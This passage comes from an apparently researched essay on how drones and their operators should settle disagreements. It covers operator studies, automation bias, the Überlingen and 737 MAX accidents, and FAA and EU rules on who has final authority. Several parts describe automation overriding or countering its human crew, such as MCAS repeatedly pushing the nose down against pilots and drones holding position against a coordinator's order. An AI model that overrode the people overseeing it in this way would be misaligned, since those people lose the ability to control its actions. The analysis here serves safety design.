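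Suppose a short route is open only if a mast and a cable are both gone. Asking the operator about both together carries a penalty of 12. Asking about the mast alone carries a penalty of 11, and if the mast is gone, the drone has to ask about the cable for another 11. With a 50% chance that the mast is gone, asking separately carries an average penalty of 16.5, so the drone should ask about both at once. Asking separately has a lower average penalty only if that chance is below about 9%.

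In real flights in a 12 by 6 metre indoor space, the system asked an average of 1.3 questions per task, compared with 2.7 for a version that asked about every uncertainty. Both completed all three tasks, while a version that never asked completed one. Three tasks are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that many of the questions from the version that asked about every uncertainty were unnecessary.

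A companion paper by Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation*, tested a version that asks yes-or-no questions aloud. In 20 real trials with several similar boxes, this drone always picked up medicine from the right box and delivered it, while a drone that couldn't ask succeeded 35% of the time. Planning took about 20.7 seconds, which is acceptable for choosing a box or discussing a mast, but a helicopter flying at 60 metres per second would cover 1.2 km in that time.

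Both systems take the operator's answer as true and discard every plan that conflicts with it. This is reasonable when the question is which box the operator meant, because the operator knows the answer. But if the question were whether the mast is standing, the drone would treat the remaining 16% chance that the operator is wrong as zero and descend without looking. A designer could fix this by having the answer change the probability, as in the mast calculation, and then having the drone check for the mast with its camera.

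Another method measures how uncertain the planner is. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots that plan with a language model. Engineers first run the planner on examples with known answers. They then set a cut-off score so that the actions above it include the right one in, say, 95% of cases. In use, the robot goes ahead if only one action passes the cut-off and asks for help if several do.

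The 95% is an average over many situations, and it holds only if new situations resemble the examples. A planner tested on a river in summer might do worse in a flood. The robot also won't ask for help when the only action that passes the cut-off is wrong. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer actions pass, and the robot therefore asks for help less often.

Neither method accounts for whether the operator can help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used records of 134 simulated missions to train a four-legged ground robot to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much with help. The robot tended to ask for help when it predicted that it would get stuck and that the operator's help would work.

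Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised the real robot for ten minutes under each of three conditions while also checking the objects it had detected.

| | No alerts | Alerts from fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

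The fixed rules raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. The learned alerts did better with fewer interruptions, which is strong evidence that the timing of a request matters. In simulation, Jiang and colleagues found that the learned alerts also did better than three other methods. But the simulated operators always responded at once, and real operators may respond late or not at all.

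A designer couldn't use this robot's training unchanged on a drone. The training rewarded progress in exploring, so a drone flying towards an undetected cable would be rewarded until it hit the cable. The drone's training would also have to penalize collisions, so that it learned to request its operator's help while it still had room to stop.

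## How operators behave when the drone disagrees

A drone's objection doesn't help if the operator doesn't notice it. Dehais, Causse and colleagues studied this problem at ISAE, the French aeronautics and space institute (*Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, 2012). They used a ground robot that, like many drones, headed home when its battery ran low, even though its operator was in the middle of a task.

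### The robot that drove home

Thirteen French defence staff with experience of operating robots each supervised the robot from a room with no view of it. The robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a target. The operator then took over with a joystick to read two short messages written on it. During this task the researchers triggered a low-battery event, and the robot set off for its base. The operator could take back control by moving the joystick, but the robot rolled away again as soon as the operator let go.

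The robot headed back to base because its battery was low, and the screen showed this in three places. The battery icon turned orange above the words "Low battery", the mode label flashed twice as it changed to "Supervised", and the mission display changed to "Back to Base". The operators had practised this failure once and knew to let the robot leave, but nine of the 13 kept steering it back to the target. They had 50 seconds to find the cause, and all nine said afterwards that they had noticed none of the three changes.

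| During the conflict | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the battery icon | None | All four |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Average number of screen areas looked at | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Heart rate above resting level | 16.8 beats per minute | 3.2 beats per minute |

Dehais and colleagues think that the conflict caused stress, which narrowed the operators' attention. The figures fit that explanation, but the narrow attention may instead have caused the conflict, because the nine operators who persisted already had faster heart rates and were looking at fewer parts of the screen before the battery warning. Nobody did the same reading task without a conflict, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. The sample is also small. Nine of the 13 operators persisted, so the true share of such operators who would do so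 could be from about 39% to 91%.

Tessier and Dehais report a second experiment, with 11 people, designed to break the operators' focus by removing what they were looking at. For four seconds, the message "Battery failure, robot returning to base" replaced the video on the screen. Nine of the 11 handed control back at once. The other two said they understood the problem but thought they had time to finish before the battery ran out. Those two knowingly disagreed with the robot, whereas the nine who persisted in the first experiment didn't know what the disagreement was about.

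A fourth warning at the edge of the screen would probably have been less effective, since most operators hadn't seen the first three. But blanking the video is risky in flight. A drone moving at 12 metres per second covers 48 metres in four seconds, so it should be hovering or flying under automatic control before the video goes blank.

### When the automation fails silently

The ISAE operators missed a warning, whereas participants in a Georgia Tech study received none. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) compared two automated pilots in a flight simulator. With one, the person on board had to steer the aircraft clear of armed ships. The other avoided the ships by itself, using a control-barrier filter like the one in the cable example.

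The 28 participants were not pilots, and their average age was 23. The filter greatly reduced damage to the aircraft when many ships were in the area. But occasionally the ships left no safe path, so the filter's calculation had no solution, and the automated pilot kept flying into the ships' weapon range without giving an alert. Agbeyibor and colleagues found that some participants didn't reroute the aircraft, and attribute this to over-reliance.

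The study also tested how well participants followed the situation. With many ships, 70.3% answered a question about the situation correctly when they had to avoid the ships themselves, compared with 44.4% when the filter was on. The gap may overstate any loss of awareness because the questions differed. In one group of trials, participants had to say how many red targets had appeared, and in the other, which quarter of the area had the fewest ships, which may have been harder. Eye tracking found that participants looked at the control station just as much with the filter as without it, so an operator's gaze may be a poor guide to whether they would notice a failure.

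A drone's safety supervisor should therefore raise an alarm when it can no longer find a safe action. Otherwise, the operator is likely to take the lack of an objection as a sign that there is no danger.

### Mode confusion

Mode confusion means that the operator thinks the automation is in one mode when it is in another. It contributed to the 2020 crash in which a drone had stopped holding its position without its operator noticing. It can also make a drone seem to ignore a command that it is following. Several of the Georgia Tech participants complained that the aircraft didn't turn when they told it to. It was turning slowly, but their display showed a straight line to the next point rather than the curve the aircraft had to fly. Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest showing the curve on the display.

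When a drone hasn't moved, its operator needs to know whether the order is still on its way, the drone is carrying it out, or the supervisor has blocked it. An operator who mistakes a delay for a refusal may resend the order, or pick up the handheld controller and bypass the obstacle checks. When the mode changes, the screen should show the new mode and the reason for it next to the video until the operator acknowledges them. The ISAE label flashed only twice, in a part of the screen that most operators weren't watching.

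### A picture from ten seconds ago

*Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, studied what people do when two machines give conflicting information. It used videos of a ground vehicle with a drone flying about ten seconds ahead. In some scenes, the drone's picture showed a truck or fallen logs across the road, while the vehicle's own camera showed a clear road. The vehicle stopped, and the 33 participants chose whether to let it continue or to take over.

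Each participant made four such decisions with conflicting pictures and four with matching ones. They took control 31.8% of the time when the pictures conflicted (about 42 times) and 7.6% of the time when they matched (about 10 times). The road was clear in all of these scenes, so every takeover was a reasonable precaution but unnecessary in hindsight. The thesis includes no test of the more dangerous conflict, in which the older picture shows a clear road and the live camera shows an obstacle.

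Decisions took 3.6 seconds on average, and conflicting pictures didn't make them significantly slower. This result is hard to interpret because of a mistake in producing the videos. In three of the four types of video, the drone's earlier picture reappeared several seconds before participants were asked for a decision, so they could make up their minds before timing began.

In a second set of scenes, the vehicle made the decision and participants could only watch. When the pictures conflicted, participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the vehicle's. When the pictures matched, they were slightly more confident in the vehicle's decisions. They felt more responsible when they made the choice themselves, but did not report a higher workload. Participants who chose to take over never had to drive, so the study probably underestimates the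 work involved.

Participants rated the reliability of the drone's information at only 3.2 out of 7, against 5.7 for the ground vehicle's. That distrust was justified, since the drone's picture was out of date in half of the scenes Andersson and Othman analysed. Even so, only three people said they would rather not have had the drone's information, and most of the others valued it for planning ahead. Several participants didn't know how old the picture was, and two thought the drone was flying behind the vehicle.

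Andersson and Othman drew up 15 design guidelines, which include displaying the time difference between the two views, letting the operator wind back the drone's video, marking on the map where each picture was taken, showing the system's confidence and always providing an emergency stop. They sketched a control station that follows the guidelines but didn't test it with operators. Showing the age of a picture would take little work, and it would have answered the participants' most common question about the drone's view.

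### Too much trust and too little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. A biased operator may miss a hazard because the drone hasn't flagged it, as in the Georgia Tech failures. They may also give in to a mistaken objection, such as abandoning a descent when the drone warns of a mast they know is gone.

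In an experiment described in the safety report, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. If an operator can accept the drone's objection with one tap but has to fill in a form to dispute it, more of the drone's mistakes will go uncorrected. The effect of time pressure is less consistent. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, people who were short of time relied on automation more in some experiments and less in others.

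An operator who distrusts the drone without good reason overrides it even when its objections are correct. A few of the Georgia Tech participants kept overriding the automated search pattern because they wanted to choose their own. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable drone can lower a pilot's trust in the whole group, although experienced pilots could tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones.

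Training can shift trust in either direction. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people searched a simulated area alongside an automated aircraft that they could override. One group first read a six-page description of the automation, another practised with it, and a third did neither. The readers were quickest to adopt sophisticated strategies, but they flew too cautiously to get high scores. Those who had practised took more risks and tried more ways of controlling the aircraft, but reported a weaker understanding of how it worked. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining the description with practice. Participants most wanted to know how the aircraft chose its path and what it did better or worse than they did. Most found the formulas behind its choices too complicated to use during the simulation.

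For a drone operator, that might mean reading that the lidar often misses thin wires, then practising with both correct and mistaken objections from the drone.

### Supervising several drones

One person can't fly many drones by hand. *GURU* (2026) cites a US military research programme in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, instead of the usual minimum of one operator per aircraft. Another programme considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. In such teams, the human sets goals and limits and deals with exceptions, while the aircraft handle anything urgent themselves.

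A simple calculation gives an upper limit on the number of drones. Suppose each drone needs 20 seconds of attention and can then fly alone for 160 seconds. The operator could supervise

(160 + 20) / 20 = 9 drones

This works only if the drones need attention one after another and the operator never rests, but problems often arrive together. If a jammer affects all nine drones at once and each takes 20 seconds to deal with, the last one waits 160 seconds for the operator. At 12 metres per second it could fly 1.9 km in that time, so it needs a safe fallback action that doesn't depend on the operator's answer.

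The ground station can help by combining alerts with the same cause. "Nine drones have lost satellite navigation" is quicker to understand than nine separate warnings. It can also rank the remaining alerts by how soon each drone must act, so that an alert about a drone nearing a cable comes before one about a search pattern.

Supervision is also harder when something unusual happens. The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) reports on a workshop where the engineer Mary Cummings described a limited experiment. In that experiment, supervising through a computer helped in normal conditions but could slow people down in a simulated accident, though it was still no worse than manual control. An operator who has just switched from another drone has to work out where this one is and what it was doing before judging its objection, so the alert should open that drone's video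 and map automatically.

### What an objection should contain

The operator needs enough information to correct the drone if it is wrong, or to change their own mind. An objection about the mast at the bend in the river might contain these details.

| Item | Example | How the operator can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Radio mast on the descent path | Check that both sides mean the same mast |
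| Source | Stored map; lidar can't confirm it yet | Add what they have seen for themselves |
| Age of the data | Surveyed two years ago | Report what has changed since |
| Confidence | 90% that the mast is still standing | Judge how much evidence it would take to proceed |
| Time left | Four minutes of hovering | Answer now, or send the drone elsewhere first |

The message should also state what the drone will do if nobody answers. The experiments on explanations tested some of these items separately, with mixed results.

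In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft asked 131 students to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 simulated missions. Software recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the screen also showed which conditions, such as rain, the software had taken into account and how they had affected its choice. With this information, students were better at telling good advice from bad, decided faster and reported a lower workload. This is good evidence for showing operators the source of a drone's objection.

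The evidence for showing operators the software's confidence is weaker. About half of the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which had no overall benefit. When it was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its bad advice but also more of its good advice. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study in which confidence information that changed over time made pilots less prone to automation bias when dealing with ice on the aircraft. But many of those pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct. A drone's confidence figure, such as "90%", is therefore most useful when shown with its source and age, which give the operator something to check.

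Explanations can also make people too willing to agree. In some earlier experiments with similar tasks, fuller explanations helped people accept good advice more than reject bad advice. In one, people became worse at telling good advice from bad. To see how a better average can hide this problem, suppose a drone raises 100 objections, of which 80 are correct.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
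|---|---|---|
| Correct objections the operator accepts | 60 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Mistaken objections the operator rejects | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Total right decisions | 72 | 82 |

The operator makes 10 more correct decisions but also accepts 12 mistaken objections instead of 8. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad an unsearched bank is compared with a crash.

Leaving operators to ask for explanations doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants could decide when to see the fuller display. They chose it on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult but not when a mistake would cost them more money, and their decisions were no more accurate. Even when the fuller display was always on, participants in this study decided faster but not more accurately, although the team's combined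 results to date still favour it. A drone should show the reason for a serious objection without waiting for the operator to ask.

Giving operators more information can also make them perform worse. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators who handled four tasks at once while automation took over some of the work. Displays that explained what the automation was doing, and why, increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at monitoring the system. They did best when the display was simpler and they could choose when to hand over a task.

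The students and the aviators may have reacted differently because the students made one decision at a time, and the explanation was about that decision. The aviators had to read their explanations while doing other work. A drone operator talking to a rescue crew on the radio is probably closer to the aviators. The hazard, source and time left would fit in one short line, with the map entry and lidar scan available below it.

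### From the laboratory to the river

None of these experiments put a working drone operator in conflict with a real drone. Bowers and colleagues recruited students and faculty, and 55 of the 60 played, or had once played, video games for more than five hours a week. These participants may learn a new display unusually quickly, but they don't have a rescue worker's knowledge of rivers or of how often maps are wrong.

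Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't had tested experts on tasks that matched their own work. When other studies of such experts and tasks did find bias, it was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully. Student experiments may therefore exaggerate how readily a trained operator would give in to a drone's mistaken objection. But experience doesn't remove every problem. The ISAE operators had used robots before, and most of them still missed the battery warning.

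The laboratory missions were also short, at about four minutes for the ISAE mission and about ten for each Chalmers mission, which is too little time for the boredom of a six-hour search to set in. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) was more realistic because it used existing data from real test flights to examine how people's trust in the autopilot changed. But those flights were meant to develop and demonstrate the aircraft, not to provoke disagreements.

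Software mistakes are also far more common in the laboratory. In the 2025 study by Tatasciore and colleagues, the software gave bad advice on 20% of 150 missions, so each participant saw about 30 mistakes in one session. If a working drone raised five objections a day and one in 200 was mistaken, its operator would see a mistake about once every 40 days, and might have stopped checking the objections by then.

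A better test would use working operators and make the drone's mistaken objections rare. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a suitable way to measure automation bias, by counting how often bad advice makes people abandon a correct judgement. Researchers could ask the operator whether a descent is safe, show them the drone's objection, then ask again. Running enough trials would be difficult. If one objection in 50 were mistaken, collecting 100 mistaken ones would take 5,000 objections, or 250 sessions of 20 objections each.

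## Who has the final say in aviation rules

Aviation authorities have had to settle the same dispute for crewed aircraft, mostly after fatal accidents. Two well-known cases seem to support opposite conclusions. Over Überlingen, in southern Germany, a crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of correct advice from onboard equipment. In the Boeing 737 MAX, software acting on false data repeatedly countered the crew's control inputs.

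### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and part of his conflict-warning system was off for maintenance. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, uses their replies to detect a conflict, and issues an advisory to climb or descend.

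| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller misses the call |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

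The Boeing's crew followed their advisory. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb, but the crew kept descending as the controller had ordered. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

The controller's order would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. He had no display of the advisories, so he didn't know that the Boeing was descending too. The two TCAS units had exchanged data so that they would tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. A crew that goes against its advisory therefore makes the other crew's advisory unreliable too.

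The Tupolev's crew had some reason to obey the controller. German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the crew's manual strongly emphasised air traffic control. An earlier warning came in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines crew followed a controller against their TCAS advisory and narrowly missed another of the airline's jets. About 100 people were hurt in the violent manoeuvres.

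In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow an advisory at once, even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew report that the conflict is over. Some Airbus autopilots can now follow advisories automatically.

This rule puts an advisory from onboard equipment above an instruction from the ground, but it doesn't apply when the equipment has issued no advisory. When the operator on the river orders the drone away from a helicopter that it hasn't detected, the drone has no advisory that could override the order. If the drone's collision-avoidance system had detected the helicopter and issued an advisory to descend while the operator was ordering a climb, the case would be much closer to Überlingen, and the drone should descend.

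### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor it used read about 21 degrees too high. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, the reading jumped to about 75 degrees soon after take-off, while the sensor on the other side showed about 15. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

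The crews could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on their control columns, but it started again five seconds after they let go. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the nose-down trim built up until they could no longer control the aircraft. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, both the crew and the software had pre-emptability, so each could keep taking control from the other.

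A pair of cut-out switches between the pilots could stop MCAS for good. A different Lion Air crew had used them the day before, on the same aircraft with the same fault, and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and its safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within about four seconds. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but by then they were flying too fast to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air, and MCAS acted again after electric power to the trim came back on.

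An off switch isn't enough if the person who uses it can't then control the aircraft. When a drone's safety supervisor detects an obstacle that isn't there, a button that turns the supervisor off would be a poor remedy if it also left the operator to fly by hand in mist.

The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 after Boeing had changed MCAS. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays inactive if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. All three changes would suit a drone's safety supervisor, but the first is the most important because it catches a false reading before MCAS acts and the crew has to counter it.

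### A system that acts late

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system also takes control from the pilot, and pilots generally want to keep the system. The US Air Force began fielding it in 2014 and credits it with saving at least ten pilots. That count is more convincing than most safety statistics because flight data show the aircraft heading for the ground and the system pulling it up. The count doesn't include any harm that false recoveries may have caused, though these have been rare because the designers insisted that the system act late.

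| | Based on | Time for a person to respond | How the crew can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS advisory | The other aircraft's transponder | Seconds, with the pilots usually flying the manoeuvre | They can decline to follow it |
| MCAS before 2020 | One angle sensor | Seconds, over and over again | Two cut-out switches, for a system missing from their manual |
| F-16 ground-collision system | The aircraft's position and a stored terrain map | Almost none | They can interrupt the recovery or switch the system off |

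Independent sensors explain only part of the difference. TCAS and the controller's screen both get the other aircraft's height from that aircraft's transponder, so a false height would make both wrong. The advisory was better at Überlingen because it was coordinated between the aircraft and used fresher data. The F-16 system relies on a map, as the drone does when it objects to the mast, and doesn't sense the ground ahead.

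The time available matters more. The F-16 system acts when no time is left for anyone to object, and the pilot may be unconscious. MCAS was meant for a less urgent problem, and the crews had several minutes in which comparing two sensors could have stopped it. An automatic action also does less damage if it is brief. The F-16 system recovers the aircraft and gives control back, but MCAS kept moving the trim in the same direction.

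A drone could have different rules for different hazards, depending on how much time there is to consult the operator. If it is about to fly into a cable that its lidar has detected, it should brake without asking. If the hazard is a mast two minutes away, it has time to show the operator its evidence and should let them decide.

### Part 108's division of authority

The FAA's proposed Part 108, published on 7 August 2025, would largely settle who has the final say on US drone flights beyond visual line of sight by limiting what a person can tell the drone to do. The proposal uses "operator" for the company or agency that runs the flights and calls the person watching the drone the "flight coordinator".

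| Who | Role in the proposal |
|---|---|
| Company or agency | Responsible for safe operation and for the competence of its staff |
| Operations supervisor | "Final authority" over the safe and secure operation of all the drones |
| Flight coordinator | Oversees the flight and intervenes if necessary |
| Manufacturer | Sets out in its instructions whether a coordinator is required and how many drones each may supervise |

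Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes the coordinator's job as "tactical oversight", which makes the coordinator the closest thing to a pilot in the proposal. A coordinator would need at least five hours' experience with the model of drone being flown. But the supervisor, who doesn't interact with the aircraft and may be responsible for dozens of flights, would have final authority. If a coordinator disagrees with a drone's assessment of a mast, the supervisor probably won't have seen the lidar scan or heard the crew's report from the bank.

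DroneXL points out that the proposal requires a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions do, so a manufacturer could, with the FAA's approval, sell a drone that flies with no human monitoring it.

Where there is a coordinator, the drone must have "simplified user interaction". The preamble, which DroneXL quotes, rules out designs that rely on manual control by stick, yoke, throttle or pedals, including hobbyists' handheld joystick controllers. The coordinator could use buttons, knobs and touchscreens only for "simple commands such as changes in air speed, altitude, and heading", and the drone's software would determine how to carry them out.

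This is enough for the helicopter, since the coordinator could order the drone to turn west and descend 50 feet without a joystick. It is less suitable for the last few metres beside a mast, where a pilot might want to edge sideways around a support wire while watching the video.

The proposal would also stop operators from using a handheld controller to bypass the obstacle checks. If every command goes through the planner, the safety supervisor can check all of them. But the operator then loses the one form of control that still works when the planner fails.

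Limits on how a coordinator may give an order don't determine whether the drone may refuse it. The coordinator can press "descend" and the software can decline because of a mast. A manufacturer could use the same touchscreen for a drone that obeys when the coordinator insists or for one that holds its position regardless.

### The FAA's reasons

The FAA points out that the industry increasingly relies on technology and that a drone has nobody on board to take responsibility for safety. It therefore wants to regulate the technology directly.

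Under Part 107, the present US rule for small drones, most operators are individuals who may not know the airspace rules, and their drones depend heavily on hand flying. The FAA therefore tests the pilot's knowledge and pays less attention to the reliability of each aircraft. Part 108 would reverse this by requiring manufacturers to test their drones against agreed standards and by moving "certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations", according to the preamble quoted by DroneXL.

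That plan is coherent, but its safety depends on how good the standards and tests are. A company responsible for safety can replace an unreliable supplier or retrain its staff, but it can't correct an in-flight fault if its coordinator has no command for it.

### The lost safeguard

Many companies that fly drones beyond sight today object to the ban on manual control. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's review of the comments, reports the argument that the ban "eliminates the safety backstop of human intervention" and would ground operations that depend on skilled pilots. Aloft, a drone software company, told the FAA that most such flights combine automation with human control and have proved safe under thousands of FAA waivers. DroneUp, which flies delivery drones, opposes removing the remote pilot from the rule.

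Pilots would also have to buy new aircraft, according to a speaker quoted in Autonomy Global's *Drone Policy Update*, because a drone with manual control wouldn't be eligible under Part 108. Companies that have invested in pilots and existing drones have an obvious interest in keeping both, and companies with highly automated fleets have one in the proposal, but these interests don't make either side wrong about safety.

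The waivers are evidence, but weaker than they seem, because the FAA granted them for particular operations with particular safeguards. A good record doesn't show whether the pilot at the controls, the visual observers, the low altitude or the empty fields kept those flights safe.

Drone U's *Part 108* asks more narrowly that pilots or supervisors keep a manual override for degraded conditions, which is harder to dismiss. If a compass fault makes the drone's heading wrong by 90 degrees and the coordinator orders it to turn west, away from the helicopter, it will fly north or south. A pilot who can see the drone can push the stick, watch which way it moves and correct it, but the same pilot indoors, with only a map display, would see the software's mistaken heading.

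### Errors that manual control adds

The link delays that make orders late also affect joystick steering. With a one-second delay each way and a pilot who reacts in half a second, a drone flying at 5 metres per second moves 12.5 m before a correction takes effect. The pilot waits another second to see the result and may well have added a second correction by then, which makes the drone swing from side to side. The delay is much smaller on a short, fast link, but long flights beyond the pilot's sight often use mobile or satellite networks.

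Pilots who watch the drone directly can also steer it the wrong way when it is flying towards them, because its left is on their right. They can't feel the acceleration and vibration that help a pilot on board notice that something is wrong.

In a 2004 study for the FAA, Kevin Williams reviewed US military drone accidents and found that human factors were involved in 21% to 68% of them, depending on the type of aircraft. The aircraft had very different controls, and Williams concluded that analyzing those controls and procedures could have predicted many of the accidents. Drones have changed a great deal since then, so the percentages are out of date, but the range still suggests that a manual mode can be a safeguard on one drone and a main cause of crashes on another.

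A few real accidents suggest that a reliable way to stop or redirect a drone is more useful than a joystick. A joystick couldn't have saved the Amazon drones in Oregon once their motors had stopped. In Arizona, a simple "don't launch" command would have prevented the second collision, and the pilots in Sydney limited their losses with high-level commands. In the 2020 crash that involved mode confusion, the operator was already flying by hand. These cases leave out flights that a pilot rescued, which rarely appear in accident reports.

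### Two possible compromises

A coalition of pilots' and industry groups has proposed keeping Part 108 largely as it is and adding a separate route for low-risk flights with a certificated pilot. DroneXL's *The FAA Forgot About You in Part 108* (2025) sets out the details:

- One pilot flies one drone, by hand or along a simple programmed route.
- The pilot passes an extra knowledge test of 40 to 60 questions and has ten hours' experience on each model, twice what the FAA wants for flight coordinators.
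- Flights up to half a mile from the pilot need no observer. Those between half a mile and two miles need either an observer or a ground-based system for detecting aircraft.
- Crop sprayers stay below 50 feet, and other drones may fly further out if they stay within 200 feet of a structure, trees or terrain.

The objection to manual control is weaker at these distances, because a pilot half a mile away can use a fast local link and may have an observer watching the drone. The coalition has a stake in the outcome, since one of its members, Pilot Institute, sells courses to drone pilots. But the plan is sensible for the flights it covers. It would do little for a person supervising nine delivery drones, who couldn't fly one manually without neglecting the other eight.

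FAA rules for light crewed aircraft offer another model of who has the final say. According to Adams and Reese's *Simplified Flight Controls for Light Sport Aircraft and Beyond*, the pilot of an aircraft with simplified controls directs only the flight path, and the aircraft's design must prevent loss of control whatever the pilot does. The pilot must still have a way to end the flight quickly and safely, and it must be protected against accidental use.

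A drone rule could copy this by giving every coordinator a "stop" command that the planner can't refuse and that starts the safest available fallback. The command wouldn't let anyone fly the drone through an obstacle, and it would work with a touchscreen. The failures that make people want to stop the drone could also block the command, so it should go to a separate program with its own source of height and attitude data.

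None of these questions had been settled by 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline for the final rule. Ryan reports that the rule had been with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations, since 10 July. The FAA had missed the September 2024 deadline for the proposal. When it reopened comments in January 2026, it didn't ask about manual control. The final rule could keep the ban, soften it or add the coalition's second route.

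### Human authority in European rules

European law is less uniform. Regulation 2019/947 defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot can't intervene. EASA doesn't allow such operations in the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation. The remote pilot must be able to keep control of the drone, except when the link is lost, and must end the flight if it puts other aircraft or people at risk.

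Riskier flights usually fall in the "specific" category, where a national authority approves them based on a risk assessment. The company must name a remote pilot for each flight or, if the operation is autonomous, assign each of the pilot's duties to someone. So a European company could get approval for a drone with a joystick, a touchscreen or neither, if it could show that the risks were acceptable.

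Drones built for the EU's two standard scenarios (class labels C5 and C6) must also give the remote pilot a way to end the flight that is independent of the automatic flight controls. This is close to the stop command suggested above, except that it forces the drone down. That is reasonable over the controlled ground that the scenarios require, but it would be dangerous above a person lying on a river bank.

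EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts aviation AI into levels according to how much authority the human keeps.

| Level | What the AI does | Human's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | Supplies information or helps with a decision | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts within safeguards | Limited, after an alert |
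| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

A drone that searches by itself but hands over control whenever its operator wants would be at level 2A. If it can hold its position when the operator orders it to descend, the operator has only partial authority, and the drone is closer to 2B. The same drone might be at 2A for its search pattern and 2B for collision avoidance, so a designer has to work out the level for each function.

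Under the concept paper, designers of the more collaborative systems should also let the AI argue for a better plan when the person's is poor, and let it act on the person's rejection of its proposal. This is close to what the dispute over the mast needs. But the guidance isn't law, and it doesn't settle who decides if the operator and the AI still disagree.

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override or stop high-risk AI. That requirement doesn't apply directly to drones covered by aviation safety law, but EU lawmakers have to take it into account when they write the aviation rules.

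### When the operator overrides the drone

Suppose the operator overrides the drone's objection and makes it descend, but the mast is still there. The drone hits the mast, breaks up and injures someone on the bank.

Under Part 107, the remote pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. The FAA could take action against the operator if the decision was careless. A record of the drone's objection, with the map's date and the stated 90% confidence, would be important evidence. It could show that the operator ignored a clear warning, or it could help the operator by showing that they had seen the crew remove a mast and had waited for a clear camera view.

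Under Part 108, the company would carry most of the responsibility to the FAA, which makes sense when it has trained the coordinator badly or set a schedule that rewards hurrying. It is less clear what would happen to a coordinator who deliberately broke the company's rules, since they would have no pilot's certificate for the FAA to suspend. A police river search might not come under Part 108, because the proposal isn't meant to replace the separate authorisations under which public agencies already fly, according to Pilot Institute.

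Compensation claims can work differently. In Germany, the keeper of an aircraft, including a drone, is generally liable for injuries on the ground, even without proof of fault. The injured person doesn't need to know whether the operator or the drone made the decision, though the keeper and its insurer can dispute that later.

### When the drone overrides the operator

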